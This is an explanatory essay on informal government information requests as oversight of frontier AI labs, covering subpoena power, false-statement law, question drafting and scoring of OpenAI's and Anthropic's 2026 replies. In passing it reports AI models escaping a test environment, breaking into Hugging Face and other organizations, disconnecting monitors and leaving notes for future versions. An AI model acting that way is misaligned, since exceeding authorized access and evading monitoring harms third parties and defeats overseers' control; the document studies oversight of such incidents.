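# Do informal government information requests work as an oversight tool for AI companies?

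## What an informal information request is and what stands behind it

An informal request is a government request for information that the recipient has no legal duty to answer. Legislators, federal agencies and state law officers routinely send such requests to companies, often as letters with numbered questions and a date for the reply. Compulsory process, by contrast, is a demand that a court can enforce. The best-known example is the subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify.

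Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Informal requests are unusually important in overseeing them because no US federal statute requires them to send the government specified safety information at set times or after set events. Some states and the European Union have passed their own reporting laws, but a federal official who wants to know how a lab tested a model, or what went wrong in an incident, mostly has to ask the lab.

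In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), a case that grew out of the Teapot Dome corruption scandal, the US Supreme Court wrote that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing" and that volunteered information is not always accurate or complete, so Congress needed some way to compel people to provide it. People who have worked on congressional investigations describe more cooperation. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026), a law review article, reports that Congress gets most of its information voluntarily and that companies regularly answer without subpoenas. For example, the House Oversight Committee collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents during a two-year investigation of drug prices without issuing a subpoena.

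These two views conflict less than they seem to. The Oversight Committee could have issued subpoenas, and the drug companies presumably knew it, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a company would treat a letter from someone without subpoena power.

### The kinds of request

Six kinds of informal request come up with AI companies, and they differ mainly in what the sender can do next.

Any member of Congress can write to any company, but a member acting alone has no power to compel a response and has to persuade a committee or its chair to use theirs. As Rapallo points out, nobody has to comply with a chair's letter either until a subpoena follows, though the chair may be able to issue one soon afterward.

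Federal agencies also make voluntary inquiries by letter, by phone or in meetings. An agency's statutes determine whether it can compel a company to answer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can follow up with a Section 6(b) order, a compulsory questionnaire that it can send to companies for a study without alleging wrongdoing. Another agency with an equal interest in AI may have no comparable power.

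A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate companies and sue them under state law. A letter from an attorney general looks much like one from a legislator, but an attorney general can go to court without first winning a vote, and state consumer-protection laws commonly let the office demand documents before it sues.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government that no law directly enforces. The company offers information, or a practice such as testing before release, without waiting for a particular question. If the company stops keeping the promise, the government cannot order it to comply, although consumer-protection law may apply if the promise deceives customers.

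Under a testing agreement, a lab lets government testers examine a model. In the United States, the agreement is usually with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. If a lab declines, CAISI cannot require the test.

Of these senders, state attorneys general have the most power to act alone, followed closely by committee chairs in the House of Representatives. Individual legislators, who write many of the letters that reach the news, have the least.

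### Who holds subpoena power in Congress

House and Senate rules let committees and subcommittees subpoena private companies as well as government agencies. A committee can either debate and vote on a member's motion for a subpoena or adopt a rule that lets its chair issue subpoenas alone.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the vast majority of House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member, who leads the minority party's members on the committee. Senate chairs generally need the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena without a committee vote. The only exceptions are the chairs of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A House chair who sends an AI lab a letter can therefore usually follow it with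 a subpoena alone, while most Senate chairs would need the other party's agreement or a committee vote.

The House practice of letting chairs issue subpoenas alone is fairly recent. From the McCarthy era until the mid-1990s, Rapallo writes, chairs issued subpoenas only with the ranking member's agreement or after a vote. When Republicans took the House in 1995, they let Dan Burton, who chaired the Oversight Committee, issue them alone. Burton issued more than 1,000 subpoenas and drew wide criticism, but other committees still copied the rule.

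Members of the minority party may also use the voting route, but they usually lack the votes because the majority party almost always has more seats on every committee. Any committee member may move for a subpoena that the chair opposes, and if the motion passes, the chair or a designee has to sign and serve it. Such motions occasionally pass. In 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat in a Republican House, moved during a subcommittee hearing to subpoena the Justice Department's file on the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein. The motion passed over the chair's opposition because some Republicans were willing to break with their chair on this subject. Rapallo concedes that the chances of success are usually small.

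A member who does not sit on the relevant committee cannot even make the motion. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents in August 2026 faced the same limits, since minority members can neither convene a hearing nor compel a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*).

In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that executive agencies must answer information requests only from a full chamber of Congress, a committee or subcommittee, or its chair, according to *Minority Party Need Not Inquire* (Seideman, 2022). That opinion concerned agencies, and companies have no obligation to answer informal requests from any of these bodies or their chairs.

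Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee at the time, then applied pressure without a subpoena by blocking the president's nominee to head that office. He released the nomination only after the White House promised in writing to respect requests from every member, regardless of party. Senators cannot block a company's appointments, but they can delay or amend a bill it wants. A lab with a large legislative agenda in Washington has reason to consider that when a senator asks it for information.

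### How Congress enforces a subpoena

A company that receives a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a judge to cancel it in advance. To challenge it, the company has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act, and raise its objections as a defendant. It might argue that the committee had no legislative purpose, that the questions fell outside the committee's jurisdiction, or that the demand violated constitutional rights. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the company can sue to stop the handover if the committee subpoenas a third party that holds its records. For a frontier lab, that might be a bank or a cloud provider.

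One of Congress's two working methods of enforcement is criminal contempt. The committee reports the refusal to its chamber, the chamber votes, and the presiding officer sends the case to the US attorney, the federal prosecutor for the district. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The executive branch maintains that its prosecutors may decline such cases, and a conviction punishes the witness but may not produce the documents. The threat of contempt can work better than a conviction. During a 1990s investigation of the White House Travel Office, Congress received contested papers on the day the House had scheduled a contempt vote.

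The other method is a civil suit, in which a chamber asks a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply. This is the better way to get the information, since a company that defies the court's order is in contempt of court. A statute lets the Senate sue in the federal court in Washington, which in 2016 ordered compliance with a subpoena from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The House has no such statute. Judges have let House committees sue, but in 2020 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the House had no right of action. The full court later vacated that ruling and the parties settled, so the question remains open.

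A third power, inherent contempt, lets either chamber itself arrest and detain a witness. Congress last used it in the 1930s.

All of this is slow and rare. Rapallo counts 23 floor votes for contempt in the House and Senate between 1980 and 2022, about one every two years. The steps from a letter to a courtroom look like this:

| Step | Who can take it | What the company must do | If the company refuses |
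|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from one member | Any member of Congress | Nothing | The member can publicize the refusal or lobby a chair |
| Letter from a committee chair | The chair | Nothing | The chair can issue a subpoena or seek one |
| Subpoena | Most House chairs alone; in the Senate, usually the chair with the ranking member's consent; or a committee by vote | Comply, or refuse and defend the refusal later | The committee can turn to its chamber |
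| Contempt citation or decision to sue | The House or Senate, in practice with majority support | Comply, or face a court | The case goes to a prosecutor or a judge |
| Prosecution or lawsuit | The US attorney, or lawyers for the chamber | Answer the charge, or obey the court's order | A fine and up to a year in prison, or contempt of court |

### What law applies to a voluntary reply

A company may leave a letter unanswered. If it does answer, two federal criminal laws may apply, and which of them applies depends on who asked.

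The first is the false statements law, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement, or conceal a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The law applies broadly to replies to executive agencies, but Congress deliberately limited how it applies to replies to Congress.

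The limit dates from 1996. A Supreme Court decision the year before had left Congress outside the law, and legislators wanted to restore the protection. In its report *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), the House Judiciary Committee worried that the threat of prosecution over any letter or unsworn testimony would discourage people from telling Congress anything. So the final law, the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, covers only administrative matters, such as payment claims and legally required filings, and any "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress that is consistent with House or Senate rules.

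A letter from a single member fits that wording badly, because the member is not a committee, subcommittee or commission. A prosecutor could argue that a member's personal office is an "office of the Congress", but the legislative history points the other way. Representative Bill McCollum, who had proposed the original exception, told the House that a chair ordinarily initiates a "review", and that the term did not include "routine fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff" (quoted in Wallace 1998, *Lying to Congress*).

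On the better reading of section 1001, it is a crime to give a false answer to a committee's investigation but not to a lone member's letter. Some summaries describe the law more broadly. Wallace writes that the amended statute reaches most correspondence with Congress, citing the Judiciary Committee's report, although the committee had rejected that idea. *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness*, by former senator Levin and former Senate investigator Bean, describes a ban on false statements to Congress in any setting, which is broader than the statutory text.

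Leaving something out is harder to prosecute than lying, because the government has to show that the company had a duty to disclose the particular fact. In *United States v. Bowser* (2020), the D.C. Circuit explained how a voluntary request can create that duty. David Bowser was chief of staff to a congressman whom the Office of Congressional Ethics was investigating over payments to a consultant. The office, which has no subpoena power, asked Bowser for all communications with the consultant. He handed over messages from an official email account, withheld those from a personal one, and signed two certifications that the response was complete. Bowser argued that a voluntary process could not impose a duty to disclose, but the court disagreed.

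The judges disagreed, because the request had given Bowser fair notice by naming the specific information and warning that the certification fell under the false statements law. In an earlier case, *Safavian*, the same court had thrown out concealment convictions because the government could point only to vague ethics standards. A committee that wants an incomplete answer to carry legal risk should therefore identify exactly what it wants and ask for a signed certification that cites the statute. The same certification on a lone member's letter would add much less risk, since the statute probably does not cover such a letter.

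The second law is the obstruction statute, section 1505 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011). It punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs an inquiry by either House, a committee of either House or a joint committee, again with up to five years in prison. The inquiry does not need a subpoena. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached that conclusion in *United States v. North* (1988), when Oliver North, a White House aide charged with misleading committees about the Iran-contra affair, tried to have the charges dismissed. The committees had asked North for voluntary answers and could have turned to subpoenas if he refused, but according to the indictment he answered willingly and misled them. The judge also relied on an earlier ruling that an inquiry begins once a chair opens an investigation within the committee's jurisdiction.

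*North* was a pretrial ruling by one judge, and three years later the D.C. Circuit held in a related prosecution that the word "corruptly" was too vague to cover a person's own lies to Congress. The 1996 act fixed this by defining "corruptly" to include making a false or misleading statement, or withholding or concealing a document, with an improper purpose.

*Bowser* again gives the best guidance on a single member's letter. The D.C. Circuit upheld the acquittal on the obstruction charge because the statute names a House, a committee and a joint committee, and the ethics office was none of these. An individual member isn't either, but the law firm Covington's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) points out that the court did not rule on that case. A cautious company lawyer would therefore call the risk low but not zero.

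It is less clear whether ranking members act under committee authority when they send letters. They can use committee staff and money for an inquiry, which gives some support to the claim that they do, but McCollum's remark about chairs is evidence against it.

Convictions are hard to win even when the statute applies. Prosecutors charged David Rainey, a former BP executive, with obstructing a House subcommittee's investigation, and the trial court at first accepted his defense that a subcommittee is not a "committee". The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit allowed the charge to proceed in *United States v. Rainey*. Heberlig recounts that the trial judge then quashed Rainey's subpoenas for congressional witnesses and later acquitted him on the obstruction count.

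Section 1001 has no special exception for agency inquiries, so a materially false answer can be a crime even when the official asked informally. Obstruction requires a pending proceeding. *Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, lists investigations by the tax, customs and securities authorities as proceedings and excludes those by the FBI. Courts have disagreed about whether an agency must take some formal step before its inquiry counts as a proceeding.

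Under the wording of section 1001, a frontier lab employee who knowingly lies to a junior tester at CAISI about a material fact risks prosecution, because CAISI belongs to the executive branch. Telling the same lie to a senator writing alone probably doesn't carry that risk. Replies to a state attorney general mostly fall under that state's own law.

### What a request can achieve

A request can fail in one respect and succeed in another, so anyone judging one has to know what the sender wanted from it.

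The simplest aim of an informal request is to get information. The request achieves this aim if the sender learns a specific fact they did not know before. A prompt, courteous reply that contains no such fact does not achieve it.

Requests can also be meant to change what a company does. Levin and Bean describe modest oversight efforts, such as calls, briefings and letters, that may be meant as much to encourage a policy outcome as to get the facts. A member might ask a lab to review an incident internally, and the lab might do so and never write back. It is difficult to credit such a change to the letter, because companies under public criticism also face pressure from customers, reporters and their own staff, and may have already planned the change. A dated promise in the reply, followed by a change that outsiders can check, is better evidence of the letter's influence than a change alone.

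The last aim is a public record. A published letter records what an official asked and when, and a reporter, a later committee or a court can cite the company's silence. This is the only aim that a member without formal power can pursue almost alone. Senator Tom Coburn did so with the "Wastebooks", reports issued between 2008 and 2014 on federal spending he considered wasteful. The Office of Congressional Ethics gets some of its force the same way. According to Covington's lawyers, it often threatens to name uncooperative witnesses in public documents and to draw an adverse inference from their refusal.

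The aims can conflict. A company that expects to see its answer in a press release will probably send the letter to its lawyers and give a guarded reply. It may be more candid on a private call, but a call leaves no record that others can check. The House Judiciary Committee weighed a similar trade-off in 1996, when it accepted weaker penalties for misleading Congress because it thought people under threat of punishment would tell Congress less.

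## Choosing who should ask and what to ask for

Once officials know the purpose of a request, they still have to decide who should sign it, what form it should take and how to word it. Three requests made to OpenAI in 2026 are good examples because they all respond to the same events. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. On July 31 two leaders of a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing. On August 3, 15 state attorneys general told it to keep its records. On September 10 Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on it to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models.

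### Who should ask

Senders differ less in speed than one might expect. The subcommittee leaders wrote 10 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the attorneys general wrote after 13 days. Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members sent the company 23 questions after 20 days. An agency official can phone a company, but an agency may wait months for permission to survey a whole industry.

Leverage varies far more. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, signed the July 31 request with its ranking Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ogles would probably have needed the chair of the full committee to follow up with a subpoena, but a request from the majority party can plausibly lead to one. Casar's letter could not, because all 29 signatures came from the minority. Minority members tend to point to legislation instead. When Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative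 Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers, they wanted to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary", The Verge (2024) reported. The attorneys general could point to existing laws, and they told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws that many of them enforce.

Confidentiality matters because a lab's answer may include details it has good reason not to publish, such as an unfixed software flaw. Federal agencies offer the best protection. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and federal employees who leak trade secrets can face prosecution. The act does not cover Congress, so reporters cannot use it to get a lab's answer from a committee. But members can release the answer themselves, and the Constitution protects them from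 lawsuits over what they disclose in legislative work. Committees also maintain that they need not honor attorney-client privilege, and a company that volunteers a privileged memo may lose the privilege in later lawsuits.

For that reason, or because of a confidentiality contract, a willing company sometimes asks a committee for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover to hand over the documents. The offer can come from a chair but not from a lone member.

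A member of Congress acting alone can pressure a company mainly through publicity. After OpenAI and Anthropic answered, Representative Casar's office published both replies alongside letters criticizing them. Committee chairs can choose between a public letter and a private call, and agencies usually keep their inquiries private.

| Sender | Speed | Leverage | Confidentiality | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
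| One member of Congress | Days | Weak: bills, press, appeals to a chair | Depends on the member's word | Usually public |
| Committee chair | Days to weeks | Strong in the House, where most can subpoena alone | Depends on the committee's word | The chair's choice |
| Federal agency | A day for one company, months for a broad survey | Depends on the agency's statutes | Strongest | Usually none |
| State attorney general | Days; 13 for 15 offices together | Strong: document demands and lawsuits | Varies by state | Often public at the start |

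A minority member with a good question should therefore look for one co-signer from the majority before collecting more signatures from the minority. Ramirez signed both kinds of request, the bipartisan one for a briefing and, ten days later, Casar's public list of questions.

### What form the request should take

Written questions suit facts that fit in a sentence or two. They leave a record, so anyone can compare the answer with the question. But the company picks every word of the reply, and nobody can follow up on the spot.

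In a private briefing, staff can press the engineers, and the lab can discuss things it would never put in a public letter. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models with advanced hacking skills. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such contacts help ensure that Congress is "asking the right questions" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). Briefings do seem useful for teaching staff what to ask next, but the public learned only the topics of these.

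The July 31 request shows how loose a briefing request can be. In a bipartisan letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Ogles and Ramirez listed their concerns, including OpenAI's apparent failure to detect the attack in real time, but they set no deadline and included no numbered questions. Only the press release, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, mentions that they wanted the briefing as soon as possible. Almost any meeting would satisfy such a request. A stronger version would propose a date, ask for the person who ran the evaluation as well as the company's lobbyist, and attach five or six questions. Staff could then send the company a written summary to correct, so that there is a record of the conversation.

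Documents written before anyone was asking are better evidence than a fresh explanation, but requests for them take the company more work to answer and give its lawyers more to object to. Senator Josh Hawley's September inquiry paired 16 questions with a demand for a wide array of documents, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked more narrowly for any recommendations of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the company had rejected or not carried out. A company would find it hard to call that request a burden, because such recommendations either exist or they don't.

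A preservation letter tells a company to keep records that may be needed in an investigation. The letter led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) lists 11 categories to preserve, including records of OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, records of earlier incidents, and notes that an agent reportedly left for future versions of itself. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence, if it didn't keep the material. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop the kind of hacking evaluation that had gone wrong.

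Among requests that need no subpoena, a letter asking a company to preserve evidence has the clearest legal effect. Courts already expect a company that reasonably foresees a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, and a company that has received such a letter would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee one. Federal courts reserve their harshest penalties for parties that lost electronic records on purpose, and deleting records looks worse after a warning.

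A preservation letter gives the sender no information, though, and the sender cannot easily tell whether the company complied. The attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to confirm anything. They could have asked when it switched off automatic deletion and named the records most likely to be lost, such as agents' reasoning transcripts, monitoring alerts and staff chat messages. Every category in the letter begins with "All materials relating in any way" to a subject, which covers these records in principle, but an engineer has to work out which systems it means.

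Giving an expert agency access sends the information to people who can interpret it. According to *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a report on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (which houses CAISI), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which helps defend civilian networks). He also asked for public answers by September 17 about the risk standards behind the release of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that OpenAI should withdraw its models if it could not show that they were safe enough to monitor.

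Sending exploit details to these agencies instead of a Senate office makes sense, since they have specialists and secure systems. But the senator does not control the agencies, and the plan depends on them wanting the material, studying it and telling him something about it. On the Justice Department's reading, they owe an individual member of Congress no answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", as Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported. A week later, Van Hollen was still asking the company whether government agencies had been involved in evaluations.

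A senator who wants to use this route should also write to the agencies and ask for a short unclassified conclusion by a set date, with any sensitive detail in a classified annex.

### How to word the questions

Dates are the hardest facts to evade and the easiest to check, because other people's records can contradict them. But a company can still evade a question about a date if the event is loosely defined. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI became aware that its agents may have used other websites to coordinate. A company can become aware when software raises an alert, when an engineer reads it or when an executive hears about it. It can truthfully give the latest of these dates, which may be long after the first. Casar (2026) noted in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, weeks before the public disclosure. It is better to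 ask for the dates of the first automated alert, the first review by an employee and the chief executive's learning of it.

Counts are easier to dodge, since the answer depends on what the company counts. Blumenthal wanted a list of all incidents in which agents "escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities". On a literal reading, that leaves out an agent that escaped but did nothing else. Casar's group did better in the letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026), asking how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorized boundary and giving examples such as obtaining credentials or disabling monitoring. Outsiders can rarely check a count, because only the lab has the logs. A drafter should define the event and the period, ask how the company counted, and accept an estimate if the company explains how it was made.

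Documents are easy to check if the requester already knows the title, the date or the meeting that produced them. Companies evade requests by sending a summary, blacking out passages or claiming privilege. Asking for a list of everything withheld, with a reason for each item, makes these evasions visible.

Companies can easily answer questions about their plans, but it is hard to hold them to those answers. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to publish retrospective impact assessments of its released models. OpenAI could have truthfully said yes and then never published them. Asking for too much also fails. Casar's group wanted a commitment to safeguards that would guarantee no repeat of the incident, which no company could honestly give.

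Vague adjectives cause a similar problem. In December 2025, senators asked eight AI companies to commit to "timely, consistent disclosures" around model releases, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), published by Senator Britt's office. Without a set number of days, a company can call almost any disclosure timely. A usable promise specifies what the company will do, by what date, and where outsiders can see the result.

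"Why" questions often contain an accusation, and the company will answer the accusation. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released Astra knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability. A spokesperson can dispute that description without giving any facts about the decision. Asking who approved the release, when, and based on which document would get more information.

The 2024 letter also contains a good example of a vague question: "What are OpenAI's post-release monitoring practices?" Any company can answer it with two pleasant paragraphs. A checkable version might read:

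> For each language model you released between January 1 and June 30, 2024, please state:
> (a) the date on which automated monitoring for misuse began;
> (b) the percentage of conversations that this monitoring covered in June 2024;
> (c) the number of accounts you suspended for misuse each month, by usage policy category.
> Please attach the written monitoring procedure in force on June 30, 2024. If you do not keep one of these figures, say so. If you are withholding one, say which and why.

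Former employees, later company reports and the procedure could each expose a false answer to part of this request. Its last two sentences matter most because they separate "we don't know" from "we won't tell you", which a general reply blurs.

Narrow questions miss whatever the sender did not think of. One open question at the end can catch some of this, and Casar's group used theirs well by asking what OpenAI still did not know about the incident. The list should stay short. Blumenthal's seven numbered questions contain more than a dozen separate ones, and every extra question gives the company another easy one to answer at length.

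### How the company's lawyers prepare

Companies' lawyers often start preparing before any letter exists. *Before the Letter Arrives* (National Law Review, 2026) advises companies to work out which committees might take an interest and study their members' earlier letters, hearings and statements. It also advises them to decide in advance who receives a letter, who preserves records, who talks to committee staff and who briefs the board. Its list of common mistakes includes treating a committee's letter as routine mail and handing over documents without considering privilege or how the documents will look.

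A careful lawyer who receives a letter will check who signed it, since a false answer to a committee's investigation carries more legal risk than one to a lone member. The lawyer will probably also ask the staff which questions matter most and compare the draft reply with everything the company has already said. Published material is the safest to send. OpenAI's reply to Casar drew on a conference talk, a blog post and outside investigators' reports. When Hawley and Van Hollen wrote in September, a spokesperson answered press questions about their letters by pointing to the company's published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

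A drafter can plan for this by listing the published sources in the letter and asking only for information those sources leave out. It also helps to tell the company which three questions take priority, name a staff contact who can settle definitions, and ask for answers under the original question numbers so that skipped questions are easy to spot.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies, but not legislators or state attorneys general, to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions within a year. The rules cover voluntary surveys as well as compulsory ones. Approval takes several months because the agency normally has to publish its plan for 60 days of comment and then submit it for a second round of review.

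The budget office's rules largely prevent an agency from writing freely to all the companies that build the most capable models, even though there are fewer than ten. The rules presume that a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry reaches ten or more recipients, and the agency would have to rebut that presumption.

The act's defenders reasonably argue that firms rarely feel free to ignore a regulator, even when the form is marked voluntary, and that several agencies may want the same facts. Public comment can also catch a badly worded question before anyone has to answer it. Critics reply that a company can limit the burden of a voluntary survey by declining it, while the delay does real damage in a field where labs release new models every few months. The act also encourages agencies to ask only a handful of firms, which leaves them with little to compare the answers against.

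The critics seem right about industry surveys, but the act matters much less after an incident. It exempts investigations of specific companies, and its rules don't cover questions to a single firm, public meetings or general calls for comment. The budget office can also approve an urgent request quickly. An agency that expects to question labs regularly could get a standard incident form approved in advance, since approval can last up to three years.

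### When asking becomes coercion

Companies sometimes object that a government request is really an order. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers followed up with visits, and a distributor withdrew the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that its "thinly veiled threats" amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

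The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not use their power to make a private company punish someone else's speech. Courts weigh the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the message mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took it as a threat.

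A lab could argue that these cases reach information requests too. *Bantam Books* began with polite letters, and a company that depends on government contracts and permits may see every government request as mandatory. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to force people to speak. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from a media watchdog, because the demand appeared to be retaliation for its reporting.

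The government's answer is stronger for ordinary requests. Both Supreme Court cases were about suppressing speech, and asking when an alert went off doesn't suppress speech. Mentioning a subpoena only tells the company about a lawful way to get the same facts. A single legislator faces even less legal risk. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered a letter in which Senator Warren urged Amazon to change how it promoted a book about Covid-19 and asked for a report within 14 days. The court found that the letter was an attempt to persuade rather than coerce, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon. Van Hollen's call for OpenAI to withdraw its models probably counts as persuasion too.

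The risk grows when an official ties a request to an unrelated penalty. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Senator Van Hollen's office (*Van Hollen, Markey Demand Hegseth Stop Pressure Campaign Against Anthropic*). The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not what the company had to disclose. An official who just wants information can avoid a similar dispute by mentioning only powers that could lawfully be used to get it.

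## Judging whether an answer is substantive

The simplest measure of how companies respond to information requests is the reply rate, the share of companies asked that sent any reply, but it counts two polite paragraphs the same as a box of internal documents. A substantive answer gives the specific fact, number or document requested, not only a general statement or a link to published material. Replies to long letters usually contain some substantive answers and some evasions, so it makes sense to score each question separately. The letters that House Democrats sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 are a good test, because both companies replied and the lead sender published a list of what he found missing.

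### The incidents and the letters

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident was in April. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while each of Anthropic's models worked alone.

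On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues sent 23 numbered questions to OpenAI and 17 to Anthropic, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). They also asked both companies to release logs of what the models did during the tests. Both deadlines were August 24. Anthropic replied that day and OpenAI on August 31. On September 2, Casar told each company that its response was "insufficient" and asked for full answers by September 15.

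### How to score a reply

An assessment should split the letter into single questions, because a company can answer half of a sentence and skip the rest. In Question 7 to OpenAI, Casar's group asked what the company was doing to prevent more incidents, whether it would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no repeat, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before those guardrails existed. The first question is easy to answer, the second has no honest answer, and the third is about plans, so a single score for all three would mean very little.

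The sender can judge a reply more fairly by striking out any question that no honest company could answer and picking the three or four that matter most before the reply arrives. Afterward, the sender will be tempted to decide that the skipped questions were the important ones, and the company's defenders will be tempted to decide that they weren't.

Each remaining question then gets one of five marks:

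| Mark | When it applies | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New specific fact | The company gives the fact, number or document asked for, and it was not public before | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January |
| Partial answer | The company gives some of what the question asked for | OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but did not count it |
| Pointer | The company cites material it or others have published | OpenAI cited its talk at a security conference |
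| Refusal with reasons | The company declines and explains why | Anthropic withheld the names of affected organizations, partly at their request |
| Silence | The company skips the question or answers with a general statement | OpenAI did not give the risk classification of the models involved |

Pointers to other documents take the most work for the scorer, who has to open each link and find the sentence that answers the question. If there isn't one, the scorer marks the answer as silence. The publication date also matters, because a company that publishes a report after receiving a letter and then cites it has released new information, even if the reply itself contains none. The sender should record such reports separately, since the company may have planned them anyway.

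A refusal with reasons should be rated higher than silence because the sender can respond to the reasons. If a company says that releasing a document would expose an unfixed flaw, a committee can offer a classified briefing or ask for a version without the technical details. If the company doesn't reply, the sender can't tell whether it has no answer, has a bad one or overlooked the question.

Lateness should have its own column, in days, so that a good answer that came late doesn't look like a bad one. Casar dated OpenAI's reply August 31, which makes it seven days late. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it September 2, the day Casar's office publicized it, but the column should use the date on the reply.

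Another column should record who can check the answer. Three grades are enough: anyone, only people with special access, or only the company. A published transcript of a test gets the top grade. A company's assurance that its safeguards would have worked gets the bottom grade, even if it is specific.

Two people should mark the reply separately and then compare their marks. They will mostly disagree about whether it gives a partial answer or no answer, and a note on each disagreement is more useful to the next reader than an average mark.

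### OpenAI's reply

Casar's office linked to both replies in a press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The marks below are based on the passages that Casar quoted or disputed, press accounts of OpenAI's reply, and what the companies published. An answer that Casar did not dispute gets the benefit of the doubt and counts as a pointer, because OpenAI relied heavily on published material. Anyone rescoring from the full replies should start with those answers.

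| Questions to OpenAI | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 11, 13 | Silence | Nothing on staff warnings, on the models' risk classification, or on how often internal models overstepped their limits in the past year |
| 4, 7 | Partial answer | Earlier activity acknowledged but not counted; new safeguards described, but no commitments |
| 1, 8, 12, 18, 21 | Pointer with a gap | One part of each missing: the fate of stolen data, disconnected monitors, the task prompt, whether the list of incidents was complete, which agencies knew |
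| 2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 14–17, 19, 20, 22, 23 | Pointer | Not disputed by Casar |
| Request for logs | Silence | Not supplied, and no reason on record |

OpenAI gets no mark for a new specific fact. Its most newsworthy statement, which Reuters put in the headline of *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), was that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". But The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described this work in its own report. Under the process described there, an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also told the lawmakers that it would monitor its systems more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Both answers are relevant to question 7, but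 Reuters reported no dates or numbers that could be used to check them.

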